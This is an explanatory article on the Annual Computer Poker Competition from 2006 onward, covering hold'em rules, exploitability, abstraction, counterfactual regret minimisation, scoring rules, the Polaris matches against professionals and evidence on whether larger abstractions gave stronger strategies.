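# The Annual Computer Poker Competition and the scaling of computation in poker programs

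## The games, the contest and how a winner was chosen

The Annual Computer Poker Competition was a contest between poker programs that ran almost every year from 2006 to 2017. University research groups and hobbyists wrote the programs, which played Texas hold'em against one another, usually for tens of thousands of hands per pair. Poker interested researchers because players cannot see their opponent's cards, whereas chess players can see the whole position. For much of the contest's history, the usual way to beat the previous year's winner was to solve a larger simplified version of the game on more hardware. The results are therefore a long public record of what extra computation achieved, but they need careful reading because a high ranking did not always indicate a strong strategy.

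### A hand of hold'em

Heads-up hold'em has two players, here Alice and Bob. Before seeing any cards, Alice must bet 5 chips (the small blind) and Bob must bet 10 (the big blind). Each then receives two private cards. Alice gets the king and queen of spades, and Bob gets the nine of hearts and the nine of clubs. On their turn, a player can fold (give up the hand and the chips already in the pot), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise. When there is no bet to match, calling is known as checking.

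Alice raises to 20 and Bob calls. The flop, three public cards dealt face up, is the king of diamonds, the seven of clubs and the two of spades. Bob checks, Alice bets 10, and Bob calls. The fourth public card, the turn, is the four of hearts. Bob checks again, Alice bets 20, and Bob calls. The last card, the river, is the nine of diamonds. Bob bets 20 and Alice calls. Both show their cards, and each makes the best five-card hand from their two private cards and the five public ones. Bob's three nines beat Alice's pair of kings. The pot holds 140 chips, half of them Alice's, so Bob gains 70.

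This was a hand of limit hold'em, where the rules fix every bet at 10 chips in the first two rounds and 20 in the last two, and allow at most four bets a round. In no-limit hold'em Alice could have bet any whole number of chips on the flop, from 10 up to everything she had left.

Results below are in milliblinds per hand (mb/h). A milliblind is a thousandth of a big blind. Bob's 70 chips are seven big blinds, or 7,000 milliblinds. Early contest reports use small bets per hand instead. In limit hold'em a small bet equals the big blind, so 0.05 small bets per hand is 50 mb/h.

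### Strategies and their worst case

When Alice decides whether to bet on the flop, she can see five cards. Bob could hold any of the 1,081 pairs that the other 47 cards allow. Those 1,081 situations make up one information set, which is the set of all game situations that a player cannot tell apart, given the cards and bets that player has seen. A strategy gives a probability for each action at every information set, for example "bet 70% of the time, check 30%". The probabilities matter because if Alice bet only when she had a good hand, Bob could infer from her bets that she had one.

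Heads-up poker is a zero-sum game, since whatever one player wins the other loses. A best response to a fixed strategy is one that wins the most from it on average. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each player, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, a program that plays its equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average over both seats, whatever its opponent does. However, Rubin and Watson (2011) pointed out in *Computer poker* that an equilibrium strategy does not look for an opponent's weaknesses, so it wins less from poor players than a program that exploits their mistakes.

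Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that guarantee. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, defined it first for a single seat *i*:

εᵢ(σᵢ) = vᵢ − uᵢ(σᵢ, b₋ᵢ(σᵢ))

Here σᵢ is the strategy, b₋ᵢ(σᵢ) is the opponent's best response to it, uᵢ is the average winnings of seat *i*, and vᵢ is what perfect play would earn from that seat. The two seats have different values, because the blinds differ and so does the order of acting, and for a game as large as hold'em nobody knew what those values were. They do sum to zero, however, so averaging over the two seats makes them cancel:

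ε(σ) = ½ [ u₂(σ₁, b₂(σ₁)) + u₁(b₁(σ₂), σ₂) ]

A strategy's exploitability is the amount an opponent who knows the whole strategy would win by playing perfectly against it, averaged over the seats. An equilibrium has an exploitability of zero.

Against an opponent who raises every hand, a program that always folds loses 500 mb/h in the small blind and 1,000 in the big blind, an average of 750. Johanson and colleagues computed an exploitability of 1,163 mb/h for a program that always calls and 3,698 for one that always raises. They also cite a rule of thumb among professionals that a strong player should aim to win at least 50 mb/h. By that standard, an exploitability of a few hundred is a serious weakness, though an opponent without full knowledge of the strategy would be unlikely to win the full amount.

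### Why entrants solved a smaller game

Johanson and colleagues put the size of heads-up limit hold'em at 9.17 × 10¹⁷ game states. The usual way to compute a best response visits each state once, which would take about ten years at three billion states a second. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) later gave a lower figure, 3.162 × 10¹⁷. That count includes only states where a player must act, not the 5.368 × 10¹⁷ where the hand is over, which probably explains most of the difference.

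The number of information sets matters more for solving the game, because a strategy needs its own probabilities at each one. On the river, a single player can face 56,189,515,200 combinations of private and public cards, and 5,670 betting sequences lead to a decision there. Multiplying the two gives 3.186 × 10¹⁴ information sets, nearly all of the game's 3.194 × 10¹⁴. Some of these are equivalent, because swapping suits throughout a deal doesn't affect play. Merging them loses no accuracy and leaves 1.380 × 10¹³. Even then, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the self-play algorithm that many entrants came to use, would have needed 523 terabytes of memory in its standard form.

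No-limit hold'em is far larger. The version in the 2007 and 2008 contests gave each player 500 big blinds and had about 7.2 × 10⁷² information sets. In 2009 the organisers cut the stacks to 200 big blinds, which reduced this to 1.4 × 10⁴⁸. In 2010 the competitors chose to multiply the blinds and stacks by 50, giving blinds of 50 and 100 chips and stacks of 20,000. The stacks were still worth 200 big blinds, but players could choose among far more bet sizes, so the count rose to 6.37 × 10¹⁶¹. This count exaggerates the practical difficulty because, as Johanson remarked, a program with 20,000 chips probably gains little by distinguishing a bet of 99 from one of 101.

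Entrants therefore worked with an abstraction, a smaller version of the game that keeps as much of the original as the hardware can handle. Designers sort hands into buckets of similar strength and similar chances of improving, and the program plays every hand in a bucket the same way. A no-limit abstraction also keeps only a few bet sizes, usually fractions of the pot. The designers then compute an approximate equilibrium of this smaller game before the contest. According to *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016), the most successful heads-up no-limit programs were all built this way.

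During play, the program has to translate real situations into abstract ones. Suppose its abstract game contains bets of half the pot and of the whole pot, and Bob bets 70 chips into a pot of 100. The program must treat the bet as 50 or 100 to look up what to do. If it chooses 50, it then plays as though the pot were smaller than it is.

A strategy that is unbeatable in the abstract game may still lose heavily in the real one, where opponents are not confined to the same buckets and bet sizes and can use distinctions that the abstraction removed. Most entrants expected a finer abstraction to leave less to exploit. Nobody could check this in full-size hold'em during the first years of the contest, because calculating a best response was not yet feasible.

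### The contest and its entrants

The University of Alberta hosted the first contest in 2006 at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition*, by Littman and Zinkevich, lists five teams, from three universities and two independent programmers. The only game that year was heads-up limit. The contest added no-limit in 2007 and six-player limit in 2008, then replaced the six-player event with three-player limit in 2009.

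| Year | Games | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Heads-up limit | 5 teams |
| 2007 | Heads-up limit and no-limit | 43 programs from 7 countries |
| 2008 | Heads-up limit and no-limit; six-player limit | 19 programs from 6 countries |
| 2009 | Heads-up limit and no-limit; three-player limit | 25 programs from 7 countries |
| 2010–2013 | The same three games as in 2009 | Over two dozen programs in a typical year |
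| 2014 | The same three games, plus three-player Kuhn poker | Total bankroll the only scoring rule in the limit games |
| 2015 | Three-player Kuhn poker only | No full contest |
| 2016 | Heads-up no-limit; three-player Kuhn poker also in the call | Limit events only if six teams signed up |
| 2017 | Heads-up no-limit | 13 programs |

*OpenHoldem* (2020) reports that a program named Slumbot won a 2018 edition of the contest, but *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (2023) reports that the contest ended in 2017.

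Alberta and Carnegie Mellon University entered year after year, and groups from Auckland, Darmstadt and Dublin also took part. Amateurs did well too. University of Alberta (2010) lists Marv Andersen of the UK and David Lin of the USA as the winners of the two heads-up limit events, with no institution for either.

The full contest was not held in 2015 because AAAI permanently moved its conference forward by six months. Waugh (2014), in *2015 three-player Kuhn competition*, explained that the organisers and many competitors saw too little time to build substantially new programs. Kevin Waugh, who chaired the contest in those years, ran a small three-player Kuhn poker event in its place. Kuhn poker is a toy game with one card per player and a single round of betting. With three players, though, two opponents acting together can take advantage of a player who follows an equilibrium strategy,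 a problem that heads-up games do not have. When the full contest returned, the limit games were in doubt. Waugh (2015), in *Call for Participlation*, told competitors that the steering committee felt these games had "stagnated".

### Playing every deal twice

Luck affects the result of a single hand much more than skill does. The contest reduced its effect by having programs play many hands and by using duplicate matches. In a duplicate match, two programs play a set of hands, the organisers wipe their memories, and the programs play the same deals again in each other's seats. In the replay of the hand above, Alice would hold the nines and Bob the king and queen. Suppose she gets one more bet of 20 into the pot than Bob did, and wins 90 chips. She lost 70 the first time, so she is 20 ahead over the two hands, although both players have had the same cards. The organisers also reset both stacks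 after every hand so that an early win brought no advantage later in the match.

The replay works because a program can restart with no memory of the cards. For matches against people, organisers had to use two humans, each playing one side of the deals. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes that duplicate play yields less data, since two hands give only one measurement. Some luck also remains, because programs choose their actions at random according to their strategies, so the same deal can play out differently the second time. The format is still in use. In *Game Arena* (2026), ten language models played 900,000 hands of heads-up no-limit with mirrored deals.

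None of this helps if the deals repeat, as they did in 2016. The organisers ran extra matches to separate the top four no-limit programs, but a fault in the random seeds gave all of those matches the same sequence of cards. Spice (2016), in *CMU Pokerbot Extends Hot Streak at Computer Poker Contest*, had already reported that Carnegie Mellon's Baby Tartanian8 came third in one of the two no-limit events. Waugh (2016), in *ACPC 2016*, moved the program up to first after new matches with fresh cards.

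### Two rules, two winners

AAAI announced that judging for the 2007 contest would consider robustness (the ability to beat any opponent head-to-head) and learning (the ability to take more money from weaker opponents). Two scoring rules grew out of these criteria, and by 2010 each of the three games had a winner under both. Total bankroll ranks entrants by their average winnings against the whole field. Instant runoff removes the entrant with the lowest average, rescores the others on their results against one another, and repeats until one is left.

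An invented example with three programs shows how the rules can produce different winners. Each figure is the result, in mb/h, for the program at the start of the row.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | +20 | +100 | +60 |
| B | −20 | – | +400 | +190 |
| C | −100 | −400 | – | −250 |

B wins on total bankroll, with an average of 190 against A's 60. Under instant runoff, C is eliminated first, and A then wins because it beat B by 20 in their match. Without C, A would have won under both rules.

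The program with the highest average did not win the 2008 no-limit event. *2008 Poker Bot Competition Summary* (2008) lists Carnegie Mellon's Tartanian2 first among the four entrants, with an average of 1.378 small bets a hand, followed by BluffBot 3.0 with 1.023 and Alberta's Hyperborean with 0.954. But Tartanian2 had won 5.371 a hand from the last-placed program, from the University of Ballarat, and had lost to both of the others. After the Ballarat program was eliminated, Tartanian2 was eliminated next, and Hyperborean beat BluffBot by 0.109 a hand to win. The same summary lists a heads-up limit event in which another Carnegie Mellon program, GS4-Beta, came first on bankroll despite losing to each of the four programs directly behind it.

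*A Survey on Game Theory Optimal Poker* (2024) reprints the 2007 no-limit table, which is more extreme. The winner, BluffBot 2.0, beat all nine opponents, mostly by modest amounts, and averaged 1.577. SlideRule finished behind BluffBot despite averaging 7.494. Tartanian came second with an average of −3.406. Its average was negative because it had lost 42 a hand to one opponent outside the top places, but the runoff discarded that result.

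Some teams entered a separate program for each rule. Alberta's 2010 entries carried the suffixes TBR and IRO, for total bankroll and instant runoff. In 2012 Alberta used one no-limit program for both. That program never lost a match and won the runoff, but it came second on bankroll to Little.Rock, which took more chips from the weak entrants, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament*, written by a member of the Alberta team.

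A close result is easier to settle in a runoff, where organisers can run more matches between the last few programs, than under the bankroll rule, where the result depends on every pairing in the field. The top two on bankroll in 2017 finished so close together that their order held with only about 65% confidence, and Waugh (2017) wrote in *2017 No-limit Hold'em results available* that resolving it would cost too much. He also explained that each score in the runoff tables is a program's average against only those ranked above it, so the winner's score is always zero.

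Both rules rank programs relative to the other entrants, so the result depends on who entered. A program could lose hundreds of milliblinds a hand to its best response and still win under either rule if no other entrant played anything like that response.

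## 2006 to 2008: from small pieces of the game to counterfactual regret minimisation

In 2006, Alberta and Carnegie Mellon both divided heads-up limit hold'em into parts that their computers could solve separately, then joined the resulting strategies into one program. By 2007, new algorithms allowed both to solve a single abstract game that ran from the first bet to the last. The new programs beat the old ones, and many researchers attributed this to the size of the abstract games, although other things had also changed.

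### Strategies joined from pieces

Alberta's 2006 entrant, Hyperborean, combined two programs named PsOpti4 and PsOpti6. *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, 2007), a thesis from the same group, describes how they worked. The designers reserved one bucket for weak hands that were likely to improve and sorted the rest by hand strength, the chance of beating a random hand. They also permitted one fewer bet per round than the rules allow.

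The abstract game was still too large for the computer's memory, so the designers solved several smaller ones. One covered the first three betting rounds and assumed that nobody would bet on the river. Hyperborean used its solution only before the flop. Seven more covered the last three rounds, one for each betting sequence that can lead to a flop.

The strategy for the opening round assumed later play that differed from what the program went on to do, which Johanson considered a flaw that opponents could exploit. PsOpti4 also left out the fourth bet of a round, so if an opponent made that bet, the program ignored it and miscounted the pot. Johanson cites a test of another strategy with restricted betting, which was exploitable for 11 mb/h in its own abstract game and for 27 mb/h once the opponent could use every bet.

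A small coaching program decided whether PsOpti4 or PsOpti6 played each hand. It kept a luck-adjusted total of each program's winnings, divided each total by the square root of the number of hands that program had played, and picked the program with the higher result. Alberta wanted a second program partly because PsOpti4 was on sale under the name Sparbot, so a rival could have prepared a strategy against it.

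Carnegie Mellon's GS2, by Andrew Gilpin and Tuomas Sandholm, did part of its computing during play. They worked out a strategy for the first three rounds in advance, using estimates of what each hand would be worth on the river. For these, they assumed that both players would bet on the river roughly as Sparbot did. Once the turn card was dealt, GS2 set up a new problem for the last two rounds, using buckets made for that flop and turn, one of 135,408 sets its designers had prepared. It also estimated which hands the opponent was likely to hold, assuming the opponent had played the earlier rounds as GS2 would.

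This let GS2 represent its cards more precisely late in the hand, but the solver often had not finished when GS2 had to act, so GS2 used the best strategy found so far. Sometimes the solver later reached a solution in which GS2 would never have taken that action. GS2 then had no plan for its new situation and called for the rest of the hand.

A rival group made that criticism, but the 2006 results do not contradict it. According to the University of Alberta's *Poker Chips versus Silicon Chips*, Hyperborean won both events and made every decision instantly, while GS2 needed about a minute to compute its strategies. Neil Burch, Alberta's lead programmer, said there that the group had entered "some of our older technology" because it had little time to prepare and wanted programs it had tested thoroughly.

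### The limits of linear programming

Hyperborean and GS2 both relied on a method that Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel proposed in 1994. It represents each player's strategy as a list of numbers, one for each sequence of actions that the player could take. Call the lists x and y. A matrix A holds the payoffs, weighted by the probabilities of the cards, so that the first player wins xᵀAy on average. An equilibrium solves

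max over x of ( min over y of xᵀAy )

subject to linear constraints that keep the probabilities consistent. Standard software for linear programming can solve this exactly.

Memory restricted the size of the games this method could solve. The matrix needs an entry for every way a hand can end, so it grows with the number of game states, and the solver needs more memory for its own calculations. Alberta's pieces had around 10⁷ states. *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) puts the method's limit at about 10⁸ states, whereas limit hold'em has more than 10¹⁷.

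Alberta's Smallbot2298 avoided the large linear program. Its designers built a list of strategies, each able to beat the ones before it, and looked for an equilibrium only among mixtures of strategies on the list. This produced one consistent strategy for all four rounds, but the computer had to store every intermediate strategy and keep reloading them from disk. Smallbot2298 did not enter the 2006 contest, but its designers later played it against the 2006 programs and found that it would have won.

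Carnegie Mellon turned to the excessive gap technique, which the mathematician Yurii Nesterov had devised for general optimisation problems. Let f(x) be what strategy x earns against its best response, and g(y) the most that any opponent can win from y. At an equilibrium these are equal. Otherwise g(y) is larger, and the difference measures how exploitable the pair is. Neither function is smooth, because a small change in x can switch the best response from one strategy to another. This makes it hard to improve a strategy by following the slope. The technique smooths both functions with a penalty d, which is smallest for evenly mixed strategies:

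f_μ(x) = min over y of [ xᵀAy + μ d(y) ]

g_μ(y) = max over x of [ xᵀAy − μ d(x) ]

The penalty raises f and lowers g. The algorithm starts with μ large enough that f_μ(x) is at least g_μ(y), the reverse of the usual order. It then reduces μ step by step, adjusting x and y each time to preserve this order. If d never exceeds D, the true difference g(y) − f(x) is at most 2μD, so it shrinks to zero along with μ. The error falls in proportion to 1/T after T steps. Carnegie Mellon also saved memory by assembling A from smaller matrices for the cards and the betting instead of storing the whole matrix.

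Alberta's new method was counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) reported solving abstractions of limit hold'em with up to 10¹² states, a hundred times more than earlier methods could handle. In 2009, Waugh and colleagues wrote that both CFR and the excessive gap technique could handle up to about 10¹² states.

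### Regret matching

CFR applies a rule called regret matching at every information set. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) credits the rule to Hart and Mas-Colell, who introduced it in 2000. The regret for an action is how much better it would have done than what the player actually did. Regret matching adds up these regrets over time and chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero.

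*Game Theory*, a set of lecture slides by Nebel and Mattmüller, illustrates the rule with rock-paper-scissors. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and Alice starts by choosing each move with probability 1/3. She plays rock, Bob plays paper, and she loses 1. Her regret for each move is how much better she would have done by playing it instead. That is 0 for rock, 1 for paper, which would have drawn, and 2 for scissors, which would have won. Dividing each regret by their total, 3, gives her next strategy, which plays rock with probability 0, paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3.

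Suppose she now plays scissors and Bob plays rock. She loses 1 again. The regrets are 1 for rock, 2 for paper and 0 for scissors, which brings the totals to 1, 3 and 2. Her third strategy is therefore 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

Alice's latest strategy may never converge, because each new one responds to Bob's recent play. Her average strategy is more useful because, if both players keep using regret matching, their averages approach the equilibrium of 1/3 for each move. Over these three rounds, her average is 1/6 rock, 7/18 paper and 4/9 scissors.

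### From one decision to a whole game

The value of betting on the flop depends on what both players will do later in the hand and on how likely they were to reach that point. CFR therefore keeps separate regrets at each information set and weights them. It holds a complete strategy for each seat, so it can calculate the average result of any action, which a player at the table could not do.

Take Alice's decision on the flop, where Bob might hold any of 1,081 pairs of cards. For each pair, the algorithm calculates what Alice would win on average if she took a given action and both players then followed their current strategies. It multiplies the result by the probability that the cards and Bob's own choices would lead to that situation. Adding these up gives the counterfactual value of action a at information set I:

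v(I, a) = Σ π₋ᵢ(h) · uᵢ(h, a)

The sum runs over every situation h in I. The weight π₋ᵢ(h) is the probability of reaching h if player *i* always plays towards it, and uᵢ(h, a) is that player's average winnings after taking action a there. The word "counterfactual" refers to the assumption that the player always plays towards h. Because the weight leaves out Alice's own probability of reaching h, the algorithm continues to improve decisions that her current strategy rarely reaches.

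The value of the current strategy at I is the average of these values over its actions:

v(I) = Σ σ(I, a) · v(I, a)

The regret for an action on iteration t is the difference between its value and the strategy's, and the algorithm adds it to a running total:

Rᵀ(I, a) = Σ [ vᵗ(I, a) − vᵗ(I) ], summed over t = 1 to T

Regret matching then sets the next strategy:

σᵀ⁺¹(I, a) = max(Rᵀ(I, a), 0) / Σ max(Rᵀ(I, b), 0)

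The sum in the denominator covers every action b available at I. If no total is positive, all actions get the same probability.

Johanson works through two updates at one information set, where Alice holds a medium-strength hand and Bob has bet. In the first update, Bob has a weaker hand that he would bet half the time. In the second, he has a stronger hand that he always bets.

| | Fold | Call | Raise |
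|---|---|---|---|
| **First visit:** current strategy | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average result of each action | −3 | 6 | 9 |
| Regret (the strategy earns 4) | −7 | 2 | 5 |
| Regret × 1/2 | −3.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| **Second visit:** current strategy | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Average result of each action | −3 | −6 | −9 |
| Regret (the strategy earns −8.1) | 5.1 | 2.1 | −0.9 |
| Running total | 1.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| **Next strategy** | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

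The second visit counts twice as much because Bob is twice as likely to bet with the stronger hand. Alice cannot tell the two situations apart, so she needs one strategy for both. After the two updates, she mostly calls.

The final strategy is again an average, but a weighted one:

σ̄ᵀ(I, a) = Σ πᵢᵗ(I) · σᵗ(I, a) / Σ πᵢᵗ(I)

Here πᵢᵗ(I) is the probability that player *i*'s own choices on iteration t lead to I. If Alice would almost never have reached this decision on a given iteration, that iteration has little influence on her final strategy there.

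Zinkevich and colleagues proved that minimising regret separately at each information set also minimises it over the whole game. A player's average regret per iteration is at most

Δᵢ · Nᵢ · √Aᵢ / √T

where Δᵢ is the range of possible results, Nᵢ the number of the player's information sets and Aᵢ the largest number of actions at any of them. When both players' average regret is below ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by abandoning the average strategy. To halve the bound, CFR needs four times as many iterations, while the excessive gap technique needs only twice as many. For poker the CFR bound is extremely loose. With the largest game in the table below and two billion iterations, it comes to roughly 50,000 small bets a hand, although no player can lose more than 24. Measured progress was far better than that.

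### Memory, sampling and time

CFR stores numbers only for information sets, and an abstraction has far fewer of those than game states. With ten buckets per round, a player's cards can follow 10,000 different bucket sequences by the river. There are 5,670 betting sequences that lead to a decision on the river, so it has 56.7 million information sets. In each one, the opponent could have followed any of 10,000 bucket sequences, and an algorithm that stored every game state would need room for all of these combinations.

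Going through every state on each iteration would still have been slow, so Alberta's version dealt one random set of cards per iteration and updated only the decisions that those cards could reach. Each iteration visited 18,496 states instead of more than 10¹². According to Johanson, sampling reduced the work per iteration quadratically but increased the number of iterations needed only linearly. After 200 million iterations on the ten-bucket game, the program had visited each state fewer than 2.5 times on average, but its strategy was already less than 13 mb/h exploitable within its abstraction.

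The ten-bucket game was too large for any one of Alberta's machines, which had 8 gigabytes of memory each, so Johanson spread it over eight. One handled the betting before the flop, and each of the other seven handled one of the betting sequences that lead to a flop. The run was only 3.5 times faster than on a single processor, because some sequences came up far more often than others and the other machines had to wait for the ones handling them.

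Johanson solved four abstractions of increasing size and played the strategies against Alberta's earlier programs. The last three columns are in mb/h.

| Buckets per round | Game states | Iterations | Hours | Exploitability in its own abstract game | Win over PsOpti4 | Win over Smallbot2298 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.45 × 10⁹ | 100 million | 33 | 3.4 | 36 | 17 |
| 6 | 2.77 × 10¹⁰ | 200 million | 75 | 3.1 | 40 | 24 |
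| 8 | 2.76 × 10¹¹ | 750 million | 261 | 2.7 | 52 | 30 |
| 10 | 1.646 × 10¹² | 2 billion | 326 (on four processors) | 2.2 | 55 | 36 |

The larger strategies also beat the smaller ones directly. The ten-bucket strategy beat the eight-bucket one by 6 mb/h, the six-bucket one by 14 and the five-bucket one by 20. These margins are reliable to about 2 mb/h, but the results against PsOpti4 only to about 20. The gains were small for the effort involved. Between the first row and the last, the number of states grew by a factor of 255, while the win over Smallbot2298 increased by 19 mb/h.

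This is better evidence for the value of size than any contest result from these years, because Johanson used the same algorithm and the same way of sorting hands throughout. However, the opponents all came from Alberta, and Johanson warned that Alberta's older programs belonged to two "insular" families. The exploitability figures also apply only to an opponent who uses the same buckets.

The method of sorting hands had also improved since PsOpti4. The new abstractions ranked hands by the average of their squared strength. Suppose one hand will end with a strength of either 0.4 or 0.6, and another with either 0.2 or 0.8. Both average 0.5, but their squares average 0.26 and 0.34. Squaring therefore moves hands with a chance of becoming very strong into higher buckets, next to hands that a good player would bet similarly. Johanson reports that programs using this measure played better.

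An eight-bucket CFR strategy beat the four programs from the 2006 bankroll event by 106 to 746 mb/h. Its smallest margin was against Hyperborean, which had won the event.

### The 2007 and 2008 contests

In 2007 the organisers ran two heads-up limit events. The "equilibrium" event gave one point for each opponent beaten, whatever the margin. Alberta's entry, a ten-bucket CFR strategy that had taken 14 days to compute on four processors, beat all 15 opponents. IanBot came closest, losing by 21 mb/h, followed by Carnegie Mellon's GS3, which lost by 32.

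The "online learning" event rewarded programs that took more from weak opponents. The organisers removed the bottom third of the field and ranked the rest by their average winnings against one another. Alberta entered a CFR strategy in this event too, along with a program that Darse Billings and Morgan Kan had developed separately. They called their program a "quasi-equilibrium" and designed it to take more from weak players. The quasi-equilibrium finished first with an average of 114 mb/h, against 112 for the CFR strategy, but the difference was not statistically significant. It lost to each of the three programs ranked directly below it, including the CFR strategy, which beat it by 37 mb/h.

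CFR did less well in no-limit. Alberta's program used eight buckets and could only fold, call, raise by the size of the pot or bet all its chips. It came third under the runoff rule, after losing to BluffBot 2.0 and Carnegie Mellon's entry. Johanson suggested that the buckets suited limit better. In limit, the bets double on the turn. By then a program has seen three buckets and can distinguish 512 sequences of them. But a no-limit program may have to risk all its chips before the flop, when it can distinguish only eight groups of hands.

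Alberta's Hyperborean08-Equilibrium won the 2008 limit event that counted victories. It beat all eight opponents, according to the *2008 Poker Bot Competition Summary*, but some of the wins were narrow. It finished 5 mb/h ahead of GGValuta, from the University of Bucharest, with a margin of error of 4 mb/h. Its lead over Alberta's other entrant was 2 mb/h with a margin of error of 14 mb/h, so chance could have decided that match.

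Alberta's Poki0, apparently a version of a much older program called Poki, won the new six-player limit event. Poki used expert rules before the flop. After the flop, it simulated many ways the hand might continue and chose the action with the best average result, without computing an equilibrium.

### Polaris against professionals

Alberta also tested its programs against people. In July 2007 a collection of them named Polaris played limit hold'em in Vancouver against two professionals, Phil Laak and Ali Eslami, who played as a team. The match had four sessions of 500 duplicated hands. A margin of 25 small bets or less counted as a tie.

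| Session | Program | Polaris's result, in small bets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Mr. Pink" | +7 (tie) |
| 2 | "Mr. Orange" | +92.5 (win) |
| 3 | A different team of programs against each player | −82 (loss) |
| 4 | "Mr. Pink" | −57 (loss) |

Mr. Pink was a 12-bucket CFR strategy, the largest equilibrium strategy for hold'em known at the time. It tied one session and lost the other. The only win came from Mr. Orange. When Johanson computed this strategy, he added 7% to the winner's payoff in every hand without increasing the loser's loss. This made betting look more profitable than it was, so the strategy was more aggressive. Mr. Orange was exploitable for 35 mb/h in its own abstraction, many times more than Alberta's ordinary CFR strategies. Laak compared it to "a crazed, cocaine-driven maniac with an ax".

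In the third session, a selection rule was meant to find the most effective program during play. A bug let it learn or switch programs only when a hand reached a showdown, so a poorly suited program could stay in play for many hands.

The professionals finished 39.5 small bets ahead over 4,000 hands, or about 10 mb/h. This lead is far too small to show which side was stronger, because the margin of error would be around 70 mb/h, based on the typical spread of duplicate results that Johanson cites. The actual margin of error was probably larger, because duplicate play works best when teammates play alike, and Laak and Eslami had different styles.

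Alberta also analysed the match with DIVAT, a method that compares each player's decisions with those a simple fixed strategy would have made with the same cards. By that measure Polaris tied the first session and won the other three. DIVAT is unbiased but does not remove all the luck, so this result is not conclusive either. Eslami said afterwards that he had played the best poker of his life and had only just won.

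A stronger version of Polaris played six professionals in Las Vegas in July 2008. It won three sessions, lost two and tied one, and finished 195 big blinds ahead over 6,000 hands. That is about 33 mb/h, which is within the margin of error for a match of this length. Polaris could run on a laptop during play because almost all the work had gone into computing its strategies beforehand.

### Did the largest game win?

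Waugh and colleagues wrote that in each year of these contests, "(roughly speaking) solving the largest abstract game has won the competition", and that the leading teams had come to rely on this.

The best evidence for the pattern comes from heads-up limit. Alberta's 2007 winner, computed from a game with about 10¹² states, beat every opponent, as did Alberta's equilibrium program in 2008. However, the quasi-equilibrium program finished level with a CFR strategy in 2007, and Carnegie Mellon's GS4-Beta won on bankroll in 2008 despite losing to four programs. In both cases the scoring rule rewarded programs for winning more from weak opponents, which a finer abstraction is not meant to improve.

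The pattern fits the other events less well. Teppo Salonen, a hobbyist programmer, won the 2007 no-limit event with BluffBot 2.0, and he seems unlikely to have solved a larger game than Alberta or Carnegie Mellon did. Poki0's win in six-player limit did not come from solving a large abstract game. The 2006 results don't clearly support or contradict the pattern, because Hyperborean and GS2 both consisted of pieces and there is no obvious way to compare their sizes.

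Even where the program built on the largest game won, size may not have been the reason. Between 2006 and 2007 Alberta also stopped joining separate strategies, restored the missing bet and changed how it sorted hands. Johanson wrote that performance improved immediately when the group moved to a single strategy for the whole game, and Smallbot2298, which predated CFR, already used one. The effect of size cannot be separated from the effects of these changes using the contest results. Waugh and colleagues later tested the effect of abstraction size directly in a much smaller poker game, where they could calculate exploitability exactly, and found that a finer abstraction could produce a weaker strategy.

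## 2009 to 2011: testing whether larger abstractions gave better strategies

In 2009 Waugh and colleagues showed that a finer abstraction could give a worse strategy in a small poker game, but they did not establish whether this also happened in full-size hold'em. In 2011 Johanson and colleagues made it possible to calculate a best response in limit hold'em. Larger abstractions did give better strategies in that game, but the programs that won the 2010 competition were far from the hardest to exploit.

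### A finer abstraction in a six-card game

Waugh and colleagues used Leduc hold'em, a two-player game with a deck of two kings, two queens and two jacks. Each player puts one chip in the pot and gets one private card. After a round of betting, the dealer turns up one public card and a second round follows. Bets are two chips in the first round and four in the second, with at most two bets per round. A player whose card matches the public card wins; otherwise the higher card wins. Suppose Alice has a queen and Bob has a jack. Alice bets two chips and Bob calls. The public card is the other jack. Alice checks, Bob bets four, and Alice calls. Bob's pair wins, and Alice loses seven chips.

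The results are in millibets per hand, or thousandths of the two-chip small bet. A player who folds every hand loses the one-chip ante each time, which is 500 millibets per hand. These figures cannot be compared with those for Texas hold'em, which is a very different game.

The researchers merged cards of similar strength, as contest teams did. In the abstraction they called J.Q.K, players know their own card. In JQ.K, they know whether they hold a king but cannot tell a jack from a queen. In JQK, they cannot tell any of the three cards apart. In all three abstractions, players learn from the public card only whether they have a pair, so even in J.Q.K a player with an unpaired queen does not know whether the public card is a king or a jack. J.Q.K is a refinement of JQ.K because it keeps every distinction in JQ.K and adds another.

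Alice and Bob can have different abstractions. For each combination, the researchers computed an equilibrium of the abstract game and took the strategy for Alice, who acts first. They then calculated how much that strategy would lose to a best response that could use every card.

| Alice's abstraction | Bob's abstraction | Exploitability of Alice's strategy (millibets per hand) |
|---|---|---|
| JQK | JQK | 755.8 |
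| JQ.K | JQ.K | 272.2 |
| JQ.K | J.Q.K | 274.1 |
| J.Q.K | JQ.K | 401.3 |
| J.Q.K | J.Q.K | 359.9 |
| None | J.Q.K | 491.0 |
| JQK | None | 219.3 |
| JQ.K | None | 69.0 |
| J.Q.K | None | 55.2 |

Moving both players from the JQ.K abstraction to the finer J.Q.K raised the exploitability of Alice's strategy from 272.2 to 359.9. Contest teams made this kind of change whenever they got more memory. The harm came mostly from refining Alice's own abstraction. Refining only hers raised the figure to 401.3, while refining only Bob's raised it to 274.1.

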